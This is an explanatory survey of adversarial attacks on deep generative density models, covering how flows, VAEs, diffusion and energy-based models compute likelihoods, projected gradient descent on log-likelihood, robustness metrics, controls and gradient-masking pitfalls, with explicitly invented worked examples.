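# Adversarial robustness of deep generative density models: attacks, metrics and whether small-scale results carry over

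## What a density model is, and what it means to attack one

A deep generative density model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, usually images, and then assigns any input a number for how probable it is under that distribution. Inputs that resemble the training examples should get high values, and all others should get low ones. The model is adversarially robust to the extent that these numbers remain stable when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input.

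Attacks on density models grew out of work on classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that adding a faint pattern to a photograph can make a deep network grossly misclassify it. Density models looked like a possible remedy, since a good model of natural images ought to give a doctored image a low score. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, pointed out that this often fails in practice, and suspected that this is partly because attackers can fool the generative model too. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, had already attacked the likelihood scores directly, and knew of no earlier work that did so. Most experiments since then have used small images, so it is unclear whether their findings carry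 over to larger data and models.

### From a histogram to bits per dimension

The simplest density model is a histogram. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are between 170 and 175 cm tall. The density in that bin is the share of people divided by the width of the bin, which is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 per centimetre. In metres the same bin has a density of 4, so a density is not a probability and can exceed one. Multiplying each bin's density by its width gives a probability, and the probabilities of all the bins add up to one. A model that raises its density in one place therefore has to lower it somewhere else.

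Histograms stop working when each example consists of many numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 3,072 values. Splitting every value into just two bins, dark and bright, gives about 10^925 bins, and there are only 50,000 training images. A neural network replaces the bins with a smooth function. Almost everywhere, though, that function's value comes from the network's structure and training rather than from any nearby example, and attackers exploit this.

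The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density or probability that the model assigns to it, and its negative is the NLL (negative log-likelihood), so a low NLL means a probable input. Training usually consists of adjusting the model until the average log-likelihood of the training examples is as high as possible. For images, researchers mostly report the NLL in bits per dimension:

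$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where D is the number of values in the input. Pope and colleagues measured an average of 3.4 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images for Glow, a widely used model. Over 3,072 values that makes about 10,400 bits for a whole image.

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) explains that a model's score in bits per dimension is the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead. A uniform model, which treats all 256 levels of an 8-bit value as equally likely, scores exactly 8, so any model that scores above 8 is worse than a blind guess. On CIFAR-10, the paper lists 4.70 for a multivariate Gaussian and 3.00 for its own best network. Even a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image amounts to 307 bits, a factor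 of about 10^92 in probability.

Likelihood scores depend on how pixel values are preprocessed. Image files store whole numbers, but many models define a density over continuous values, which can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by putting a narrow spike on every whole number. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual fix, dequantization, which adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to each pixel value before scoring. The paper shows that the average score on the noisy data then cannot exceed the log-likelihood of a corresponding model on the original whole numbers. Rescaling pixels from the range 0–256 to the range 0–1 also shifts every score by 8 bits per dimension. This constant cancels when comparing an image before and after an attack, but not when comparing papers that use different scales.

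Bits per dimension also differ between data sets for reasons that have little to do with the model. Van den Oord and colleagues reached 3.00 on CIFAR-10 and 3.86 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at the same 32 × 32 size. They attributed the difference to ImageNet's greater variety and to the way its images had been downsized, which left less blur and so made neighbouring pixels less predictable. At 64 × 64, the ImageNet figure was 3.63. The same rise in bits per dimension after an attack may therefore mean different things on a small data set and a large one.

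### How the main families of models obtain a density

Autoregressive models split the joint probability of an image into a product of conditional probabilities, one for each value given all the values before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Van den Oord and colleagues' network goes through an image pixel by pixel, row by row. Within a pixel it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities that sum to one, one for each possible colour value. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the image's actual values gives its exact log-likelihood. Language models work the same way, with pieces of words in place of colour values.

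A normalizing flow starts from simple random noise u, typically Gaussian, and turns it into an image x = T(u) through a transformation T that is smooth and invertible. If T stretches a small region to twice its volume, the same probability has to fill twice the space, and the density halves. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, write this change of variables as

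$$\log p(x) = \log p_u\big(T^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det J_{T^{-1}}(x)\right|$$

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, and its determinant measures the local change in volume. The value is exact. An input can get a low score because it maps back to improbable noise or because of the volume term, and an attacker can exploit either. Flows pay for exactness with rigidity: the noise must have as many dimensions as the image, and designers have to choose steps whose determinants are cheap to compute.

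Variational autoencoders (VAEs) give up on exactness. A decoder network turns a latent vector z, usually much shorter than the image, into a distribution over images, and the likelihood of an image is an average over every z that might have produced it, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. Nobody can compute this integral for a deep network. The VAE therefore adds an encoder, which takes the image and returns a distribution q(z | x) over plausible latent vectors. The model then computes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

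$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes an encoder output far from the prior p(z), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a nonnegative measure of how far one distribution is from another. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the ELBO equals log p(x) minus another KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the correct distribution over z given x. The ELBO therefore never exceeds the true log-likelihood under the model, and the gap between the two is the encoder's error.

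That gap complicates any attack on a VAE, because the ELBO has two ways to fall:

$$\text{ELBO}(x) - \text{ELBO}(x+\delta) = \big[\log p(x) - \log p(x+\delta)\big] + \big[\text{gap}(x+\delta) - \text{gap}(x)\big]$$

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image. A large drop may mean that the model's density is low at x + δ, or only that the encoder is inaccurate there. Distinguishing the two requires a better estimate of log p(x). Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, proposed estimating it with annealed importance sampling, which moves samples of z in many small steps from the prior towards the latent vectors that fit the image.

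Energy-based models use a network that returns one number for each input, the energy E(x), and define the density as

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the integral of the numerator over every possible input. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, stress the freedom this allows, since almost any network will do, and also the price: Z is unknown, which makes training difficult. Without Z there is no figure in bits per dimension. An attacker hardly suffers from this, because Z is the same for all inputs and drops out of any comparison. The fall in log-likelihood from x to x + δ is simply E(x + δ) − E(x).

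Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a fixed process adds Gaussian noise to an image until only noise remains, and the network learns to estimate the clean image. This is equivalent to estimating the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, which points in the direction that increases a noisy image's density fastest. If we treat the successively noisier copies as latent variables, the model has an ELBO like that of a VAE. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that estimating the likelihood in practice amounts to computing this bound.

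There is a second route to a number. The noising process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which passes through the same distribution at every time t:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

The designer chooses f and g, which set the drift and the strength of the noise, and the network supplies the score. Solving the equation from image to noise turns the diffusion model into a kind of continuous flow. The log-density of the image is the log-density of the final noise plus the integral of the right-hand side's divergence along the path. This integral plays the role of the log-determinant. Computing it requires many network evaluations per image, and the result also depends on choices outside the network, such as the dequantization method. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for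 Diffusion ODEs* (2023) reports that uniform dequantization gave clearly worse likelihoods than noise from a truncated normal distribution.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do not provide a density. A GAN trains a generator, which turns a noise vector into an image, against a second network that tries to tell the generator's outputs from real images. The generator has no inverse, and the noise vector is usually much shorter than the image, so the outputs cover only a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images, and almost every real photograph lies off it. One can estimate a density by drawing many samples and summing small Gaussians centered on them, but these Parzen window estimates are unreliable in high dimensions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Theis and colleagues found that a crude clustering model scored 313 nats (units of the natural logarithm, 1.44 bits each),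 more than the 243 scored by samples from the true distribution. Attacks on GANs therefore have to target their outputs.

### What an attacker wants

A density model has no labels, so failure can't mean returning the wrong label, as it does for a classifier, and the attacker needs another definition. All such attacks have a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured in some norm. The attacker usually searches within this budget by projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the model's gradients.

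In a *likelihood-lowering attack* the starting point is a genuine image, and the attacker looks for the change that makes the model treat it as improbable:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \log p(x + \delta)$$

The picture still looks normal to a person, but its true density may have changed, because natural images may contain no such noise. Nobody knows the true density for photographs.

A *likelihood-raising attack* maximizes the likelihood instead of minimizing it, and starts from an input unlike the data. Pope and colleagues started with images of random noise and searched for small changes that would give them the scores of real photographs. Condessa and Kolter left this case for later work and called it substantially more challenging, partly because it is hard to describe the distribution of everything that is not data. A defender can train on perturbed photographs but has no comparable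 collection of all the inputs a model should reject.

Researchers name these two attacks in opposite ways. Pope and colleagues call lowering the likelihood of real data an "in-distribution" attack, after the input the attacker starts from. Condessa and Kolter call the same attack "out-of-distribution", after where the input ends up, and they call raising the likelihood of foreign data "into-distribution". A reader who comes across a defence against "out-of-distribution" attacks has to check the formula to learn which attack is meant.

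The remaining goal is to change the model's output. In a *latent attack*, a small change to the input shifts the encoder's output so that the decoder reconstructs something else, such as a different digit. Pope and colleagues report that Kos, Fischer and Song attacked VAEs this way in 2018. Attackers of image generators and language models also try to change the output.

The quality of a model's samples is weak evidence about its density. Theis and colleagues show this with a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood on any image is still at most 4.61 nats below the good model's, while different models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Claims about a model's outputs and claims about its likelihoods therefore need separate evidence.

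### Who relies on the score, and which data researchers use

The simplest use of a density model is anomaly detection, which flags any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. Pope and colleagues give the example of medical imaging, where an attack that raises the likelihood could hide an abnormal scan and one that lowers it could cause a false alarm. Generative classification fits one density to each class and picks the class with the largest p(x | y) p(y), so an attacker can lower one density, raise another, or do both. Some detectors of machine-written text flag passages to which a language model assigns an unusually high probability, so someone who wants to pass off such text as human has to lower that probability without making the writing worse.

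The experiments use only a few data sets. Synthetic two-dimensional points come from a formula, so researchers know the true density everywhere and can check whether a model's score fell further than it should have. Pope and colleagues, for example, drew the worst possible perturbations for a two-dimensional Gaussian. Results in two dimensions are weak evidence about how models behave in three thousand. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of digits at 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values each, and papers often report its likelihoods in nats per image. CIFAR-10 has colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. LSUN has millions of pictures of scenes, of which density modellers mostly use the bedrooms. The original CelebA and LSUN images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, but researchers usually shrink them before training, so results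 on these data sets may still be about small images.

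## How an attack is carried out and how its effect is scored

Researchers took the standard attack on density models, projected gradient descent (PGD), from work on classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated an attack as an optimization problem: among all the changes δ that the budget allows, find the one that gives the largest loss. Pope and colleagues put the NLL in place of the classifier's loss and otherwise kept the method. One step is

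$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p(x+\delta_t)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which the log-likelihood rises. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the step size α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then replaces any change that exceeds the budget with the nearest allowed one.

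### PGD on a log-likelihood, step by step

The attacker first has to fix a norm and a pixel scale, because the change that ε allows depends on both. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value may change by more than ε, so projecting means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8 each, while an ℓ2 budget of 8, spread evenly, allows only 0.14 each. Pope and colleagues' ε of 8 makes sense only for pixels that run from 0 to 255. *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE* (Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) used pixels between −1 and 1 and an ε of 0.06 around test images, which is 7.65 grey levels and nearly the same budget.

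An invented image with two pixels shows the procedure. Its grey levels are 105 and 101, and the model treats them as independent Gaussians, both with mean 100, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Leaving out constants, the NLL in nats is

$$\frac{(x_1-100)^2}{200} + \frac{(x_2-100)^2}{2} = 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625$$

With ε = 2 and α = 1, the attack starts from δ = 0. Both pixels are above their mean, so the first step moves them up, to 106 and 102, and the NLL rises to 2.18. The second step moves them to 107 and 103 and raises the NLL to 4.745. A third step would increase both changes to 3, but the projection cuts them back to 2, so the attack is finished. The log-likelihood has fallen by 4.12 nats, of which 4.00 come from the second pixel, whose variance under the model is small.

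Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget instead of from zero perturbation. One reason is that the gradient is zero at a peak of the density, so an attack that starts exactly there never moves. But in this example, a quarter of random starts put the second pixel below 100, where the gradient leads down to 99 and the attack ends with an NLL of only 0.745. The attacker therefore restarts several times and keeps the highest NLL for each image.

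The number of restarts needed depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, even though the perturbations were far apart. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but did not rule out isolated points with higher loss. These experiments used classifiers, and log-likelihoods may not behave the same way.

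The step size α has to suit the number of steps. With ε = 8 and ten steps, an attack that starts from the centre cannot reach the edge of the budget if α is below 0.8, and a very large α makes pixel values jump back and forth between the limits. After each step the attacker also clips the image to the valid pixel range. If the attack has to work after the image is saved as an ordinary file, the attacker rounds the image to whole grey levels at the end and scores it again.

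### Other goals, and attackers without gradients

For a likelihood-raising attack, the attacker flips the sign in the update. In the two-pixel example, the best result is 103 and 100, which lowers the NLL by only 0.58 nats, whereas the opposite attack can raise it by 4.12. This is because a Gaussian's log-density has a maximum but no minimum, which leaves more room to lower it than to raise it. A likelihood-raising attack succeeds if the foreign input scores as high as genuine images. The budget still matters, even though the result doesn't have to pass for the original. When Arvinte and colleagues limited the attack only by the valid pixel range, it found single-coloured pictures that scored higher than CIFAR-10 test images. An attack with so loose a limit identifies the inputs the model scores highest but provides little information about the effect of small changes.

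Latent attacks need a different objective. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) sorted earlier attacks by f, the output the attacker tries to change (the encoder's distribution, the decoded image or the prediction of a classifier that reads the latent vector), and by Δ, the measure of how much it changes. An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation δ to an image x that maximizes Δ[f(x + δ), f(x)]. It has to start from a nonzero δ, because Δ is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0 and gives no gradient there. A targeted attack picks another image x′ and minimizes Δ[f(x + δ), f(x′)]. In their comparison, no Δ was consistently best for attacking the encoder.

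Some attackers can obtain scores but no gradients. They can estimate a gradient by nudging each value up and down, which takes 6,144 queries per step on a CIFAR-10 image, or try random directions and keep the changes that improve the attack. In a transfer attack, they run PGD on their own model and use the result on the target. Mądry and colleagues found that their best classifiers resisted transfer attacks much better than direct ones, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

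### What each metric measures

The most common metric is the *mean NLL after attack*. A few extreme images can determine it. If 99 images score 6 bits per dimension and one scores 2 million, the mean is about 20,000. The *median* would be 6, but it also stays normal when an attack ruins 40% of the images. Reporting both, along with some higher percentiles, is best.

*Sensitivity* compares each image with itself:

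$$s(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\big[\log p(x) - \log p(x+\delta)\big]$$

Any attack gives only a lower bound on a model's sensitivity, because a worse perturbation may exist. Sensitivity also depends on how much the model's log-likelihood differs between inputs in general. Taking the square root of a model's density everywhere and rescaling the result to integrate to one halves all differences in log-likelihood, and therefore the sensitivity. Yet every ranking of images is unchanged, and a detector with a suitably adjusted threshold makes the same decisions.

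A sensitive model may also be right, since the true density may fall just as steeply. The *excess drop* subtracts this legitimate part. With p* for the true density,

$$\text{excess drop} = \big[\log p(x) - \log p(x+\delta)\big] - \big[\log p^*(x) - \log p^*(x+\delta)\big]$$

Suppose the second pixel in the example has a true standard deviation of 2, but the model assumes 1. The attack then lowers the true log-density by 1.12 nats, so the excess drop is 4.12 − 1.12 = 3.00 nats. If the model were exactly right, the sensitivity would be the same but the excess drop would be zero. The perturbation with the largest sensitivity may not have the largest excess drop, so an attacker who wants a large excess drop should maximize it directly.

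Calculating the excess drop requires p*, which is unknown for photographs. As a compromise, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses digits that resemble MNIST but are generated from latent vectors with a known Gaussian distribution for each class. The density of an image is then an integral over the latent vectors, which importance sampling can estimate. On test images, this estimate correlated strongly with the known latent density. However, an attacked digit usually looks unlike anything the generator would produce, so its estimated density depends heavily on the pixel noise that the researchers assume. The excess drop is also useless where p* is zero, because the true fall is infinite and any finite fall is too small.

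*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random attacked image has a higher NLL than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. A high AUROC is good if the detector should catch tampering but bad if it should ignore faint noise. AUROC can be close to 0.5 even when the model is quite sensitive. If clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension and the attack adds 0.1 to every image, AUROC is only 0.56, although each image has become far less probable.

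For latent attacks, researchers compare reconstructions. *MS-SSIM*, the multi-scale structural similarity index, compares two images at several resolutions and gives 1 for identical ones. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, look for a value near 1 between the original and attacked inputs and a low value between their reconstructions. A decoder that turns every input into the same grey blur would score 1 on the reconstructions and so appear robust, so researchers also need to report the quality of the clean reconstructions.

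The *latent KL divergence* measures how far the attack moved the encoder's output, usually as the average of the divergences in both directions. Its scale depends on the model. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so halving σ quadruples the divergence for the same movement. In their 2021 paper, Kuzina and colleagues attacked a deep VAE trained on faces through its top latent layers. When they extended the attack from one latent variable to eight, the divergence rose from 270 to 803, but the picture changed less, with MS-SSIM between the reconstructions rising from 0.25 to 0.46. The reconstructions are therefore better evidence of how an attack affects outputs.

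*Sample quality* can show how much a defence worsens the images a model generates, though it doesn't measure robustness. The usual score is FID (Fréchet Inception distance), which compares generated and real images through the features of a trained classifier, and lower is better. In 2022 Kuzina and colleagues listed an FID of 2.1 for their own VAE on coloured digits and between 11.7 and 15.5 for defences from earlier papers. Those defences also resisted attacks on a classifier much better, but Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the earlier papers, so the comparison can't show whether greater robustness lowers sample quality.

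A *certified bound* is a proven upper limit on the model's sensitivity, whereas an attack establishes a lower limit. A wide gap between the two may mean that the attack is weak or the proof is loose. For VAEs, the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a certified floor for the ELBO also limits how far an attack can lower the log-likelihood, but a certified ceiling on the ELBO does not limit how far an attack can raise it.

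### Controls

The first control is random noise of the same size as the attack, because any added noise may lower even a good model's score. In the two-pixel example, noise drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 lowers the score by 0.67 nats on average, random changes of exactly plus or minus 2 lower it by 2.02, and the attack lowers it by 4.12. PGD with sign steps pushes most changes to the limit, so random changes of plus or minus the limit are the fairer comparison. Pope and colleagues used uniform noise, whose average squared size is a third as large, which makes their attacks look somewhat stronger relative to the baseline than they are.

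The second control is the uniform model, which scores 8 bits per dimension on every image, clean or attacked. It therefore has zero sensitivity and a perfect certificate, although it is useless as a density model. A mixture of 99% any flow and 1% the uniform model has at least a hundredth of the uniform density everywhere, so on CIFAR-10 its NLL can never exceed 8 + 6.64/3,072 = 8.002 bits per dimension, whatever the attacker does. Mixing raises the NLL of a clean image by at most 0.015 bits over the whole image, and a detector that rejects everything above 5 bits per dimension still rejects the same attacked photographs. The difference between an attacked score of 20 and one of 2 million therefore reflects how the model's density behaves far out in its tails, which matters in few applications.

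A paper should report the clean NLL beside the attacked one. A defence can always increase stability by spreading the density more thinly, and only the clean NLL shows how much this worsens the model's fit to clean data.

Finally, the researcher should add steps until the result stops changing. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps, but density models can take longer. On RealNVP, a flow that Pope and colleagues trained on faces, the NLL was 14.3 after 10 steps and 24.9 after 50. Figures from an unfinished attack are lower bounds on its effect, and comparing them can mislead when two models need different numbers of steps. A plateau does not prove that the attack worked, since an attack with useless gradients levels off immediately.

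### Faults in the measurement

Exact likelihoods take a lot of computation for some models, so attackers optimize a quick estimate. The estimate equals the log-likelihood plus an error, and PGD raises whichever of the two is easier to raise. Arvinte and colleagues attacked through a fast equation solver and rescored the results with an accurate one. Rescoring lowered the log-likelihood per dimension of one image from the attack without a budget from 4.88 to 3.72, and raised that of one image from an attack on the latent code from 4.67 to 6.69. The error can evidently be positive or negative, so only the accurate score belongs in a results table.

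With VAEs the cheap estimate is the ELBO, which can collapse when the attack fools the encoder, while the marginal likelihood log p(x + δ) hardly moves. Kuzina and colleagues proved in 2022 that for very small changes the correct distribution over latent vectors barely shifts: its KL divergence from the original one shrinks faster than the change itself. This holds only in the limit of tiny changes and does not bound the likelihood, but it suggests a cheap test. Any distribution over z gives a valid lower bound, so the researcher can use the encoder's output for the *clean* image:

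$$\log p(x+\delta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x+\delta \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ELBO falls from −90 to −250 nats under attack and that this second bound gives −100. The marginal log-likelihood of the attacked image is then at least −100, and the encoder's error is at least 150 nats. Ordinary importance sampling can miss this error because it draws latent vectors from the encoder's output distribution, which the attack has distorted. In 2021 Kuzina and colleagues estimated the clean NLL by importance sampling but scored attacked faces with a variant of the ELBO. The attacked faces scored worse than real ones, but it is still unclear how much of that difference was due to the density.

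Random estimators cause two further errors. A VAE's ELBO depends on randomly drawn latent vectors, and a diffusion model's likelihood usually depends on a random vector used to estimate the divergence. If every step of the attack uses a new draw, the gradient is noisy and the attack looks weak. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many draws and is described in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). If every step uses the same draw, the attack may exploit that draw, so Arvinte and colleagues fixed the vector during the attack and used fresh ones for the final score. The result chosen from several restarts also needs rescoring with fresh draws, because the worst of ten noisy scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations worse than the mean even if the attack did nothing.

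Noisy gradients are one case of *masked gradients*, where a model seems robust because its gradients do not help the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences presented at a single machine learning conference relied on this. Other causes are steps without a usable derivative, such as rounding, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds numerical instability, a risk for flows that multiply many scale factors. Masking often shows in how an attack behaves. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticizes the evaluation of Sabre, a defence for classifiers, in which 100 steps of PGD did less damage than a single step. A longer attack can always keep the best result so far, so the attack was broken. Arvinte and colleagues saw one of their attacks become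 unstable and sometimes diverge, and took this as a sign of masking. When they dropped half of the objective, the attack converged better and reached a higher likelihood.

Attacks that use no gradients are a useful check, because they should never beat a working PGD, but passing such checks does not prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues this about defences that inject noise, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls its own recommendations "neither necessary nor sufficient". The attacker also has to optimize through the defence. In 2022 Kuzina and colleagues defended a VAE by moving the latent vector through a random chain of steps towards more probable values. They then let the attacker optimize through those steps and found the attack much harder to construct. That may be real robustness, but unhelpful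 gradients through a long random chain would produce the same result, and they mention that the randomness may make attacks harder.

Overflow can dominate a mean score, and the exponential scale factors in a flow quickly reach the single-precision limit of about 3.4 × 10^38. Even without overflow, a few huge scores determine most of the average. Pope and colleagues show an attacked image of a frog that scores 150 bits per dimension under Glow, but the mean over the CIFAR-10 test set at the same ε is 2.0 × 10^6. The frog may be atypical, but a median would have shown whether most images score closer to the frog or to the mean.

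Many attacks are so slow that researchers test them on only a few images. Arvinte and colleagues used 20 per attack. If an attack fails on all 20, its true success rate may still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 50 images, that limit falls to 6%. Adding targets doesn't replace adding images. For example, the 45 attacked faces of Kuzina and colleagues in 2021 came from 15 originals.

### Reading a results table

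All numbers in this table are invented. The table compares three flows and the uniform model on CIFAR-10-sized images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255 grey levels. Scores are in bits per dimension.

| | Flow A | Flow B | Flow C | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, mean | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Random signs (±8), mean | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| PGD, 1 step, mean | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
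| PGD, 10 steps, mean | 12,000 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps, mean | 31,000 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps, median | 14 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Gradient-free search, mean | 9.5 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Number of images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

The uniform model has the smallest mean fall under 100 steps of PGD (0), followed by flow C (1.3) and flow B (1.9). Applying the following checks changes this ranking.

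1. Is the clean score any good? The uniform model drops out here. Flow B is worse than flow A by 0.4, or about 1,200 bits per image, which is the price of its stability.
2. Does the attack beat noise of the same size? On flow C it does not (4.8 against 5.2), so the attack failed. On flow B, noise alone accounts for 0.7 of the 1.9.
3. Do more steps do more damage, and does the damage level off? Flow B passes. Flow C gets better scores under longer attacks, which points to masked gradients. The mean for flow A is still rising.
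4. Does a search without gradients do worse than PGD? On flow C it reaches 7.8, so the real fall is at least 4.3, more than twice the fall that PGD found on flow B.
5. Do the mean and the median agree? For flow A a single image at 31 million would be enough to produce the mean. The median of 14 is still worse than a blind guess, so the model is fragile, but the factor of two thousand between the two figures comes from outliers.
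6. Are there enough images? Twenty are too few for any claim that flow C is robust.
7. Is the score the likelihood itself? For these flows it is. A VAE would need another row with a better estimate than the ELBO, and a diffusion model one with an accurate solver.
8. How far should the score have fallen? Flow B's rise from 3.7 to 5.6 could be an error, or a fair judgement of photographs with unnatural grain. No row of the table can decide this, because the excess drop requires data whose true density is known.

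## What can be proved, and what data with a known density show

For a Gaussian, both the true density and the best possible attack have exact formulas, which give the drop in score that the attack should cause. Pope and colleagues solved this case because a linear flow, the simplest kind, turns Gaussian noise into another Gaussian.

### The best attack on a Gaussian

Let the Gaussian have mean μ and covariance matrix K. The log-density of a perturbed point is

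$$\log p(x+\delta) = \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu+\delta)^T K^{-1}(x-\mu+\delta)$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε tries to maximize the quadratic term. This term is convex, so its maximum lies on the sphere ‖δ‖ = ε. At the maximum, the term's gradient must point in the same direction as δ, because otherwise the attacker could increase the term by moving along the sphere. This gives the condition $K^{-1}(x-\mu+\delta) = \nu\,\delta$ for some number ν.

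The condition is easiest to read along the axes of the Gaussian's elliptical contours, which are the eigenvectors of K. Write λᵢ for the variance along axis i and dᵢ for the point's offset from the mean along it. Then

$$\delta_i = \frac{d_i}{\nu\lambda_i - 1}, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i^2 = \epsilon^2, \qquad \nu\lambda_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

The attacker only has to solve for ν, usually numerically. Every coordinate moves away from the mean. The denominator is smallest along the narrowest axis, so a given offset produces the largest move there. The published theorem has 2η in place of ν and a misprint in the definition of the offsets, which is correct in the proof.

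If the variance is σ² in every direction, the attack pushes the point straight away from the mean, and the log-density of a point at distance r falls by (2εr + ε²)/(2σ²) nats. If the point is exactly at the mean, the attack moves it a distance ε along the narrowest axis, and its log-density falls by ε²/(2λ_min) nats.

In a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.01, moving a point from the mean by an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 along the narrow axis lowers its log-density by 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 nats. Moving it the same distance along the wide axis lowers the log-density by 0.045 nats, a hundred times less. For a point one standard deviation out on both axes, at (1, 0.1), the best perturbation is about (0.008, 0.300), which lowers the log-density by 7.5 nats. Moving that point straight away from the mean, which would be the best attack on a round Gaussian, lowers it by only 0.69 nats.

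Photographs vary little along many directions in pixel space. Neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal, so making one brighter and the other darker moves the image along a direction with very little variance, while brightening both moves it along one with much more. The best attack on a Gaussian fitted to photographs would therefore look like fine grain.

If the data come from this two-dimensional Gaussian, the true log-density also falls by 4.5 nats, so the excess drop is zero. A perfect model can be arbitrarily sensitive, since the drop in log-density at the mean grows without limit as the narrow variance shrinks to zero.

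Small errors in the narrow variance matter far more under attack than on clean data. A model that assumes a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.01 loses 0.10 nats on average on clean data, but under the attack from the mean its log-likelihood falls by 2.25 nats when it should fall by 4.5. A model that assumes 0.005 loses 0.15 nats on clean data, and its log-likelihood falls by 9 nats under the same attack. So two models with nearly the same clean NLL can have excess drops of −2.25 and +4.5 nats.

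### What happens in more dimensions

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never lie near its mean, even though the density is highest there. Their distance from it is close to √D for a unit Gaussian, one with variance 1 in every direction. The worst-case loss is εr + ε²/2, so it grows with that distance. In a random direction, the first term is as likely to help as to hurt and averages zero, which leaves ε²/2 in any number of dimensions. With an ℓ2 budget of 1:

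| Unit Gaussian, ℓ2 budget 1 | D = 2 | D = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the mean | 1.25 | 55.4 |
| Worst-case fall, nats | 1.75 | 56 |
| Average fall in a random direction, nats | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case fall, bits per dimension | 1.26 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviation of clean log-densities, nats | 1.0 | 39 |

The worst direction is 3.5 times as bad as a random one in two dimensions and 112 times as bad in 3,072 dimensions. Testing with random noise therefore greatly underestimates how bad the worst case is in high dimensions, even for a perfect model of very simple data.

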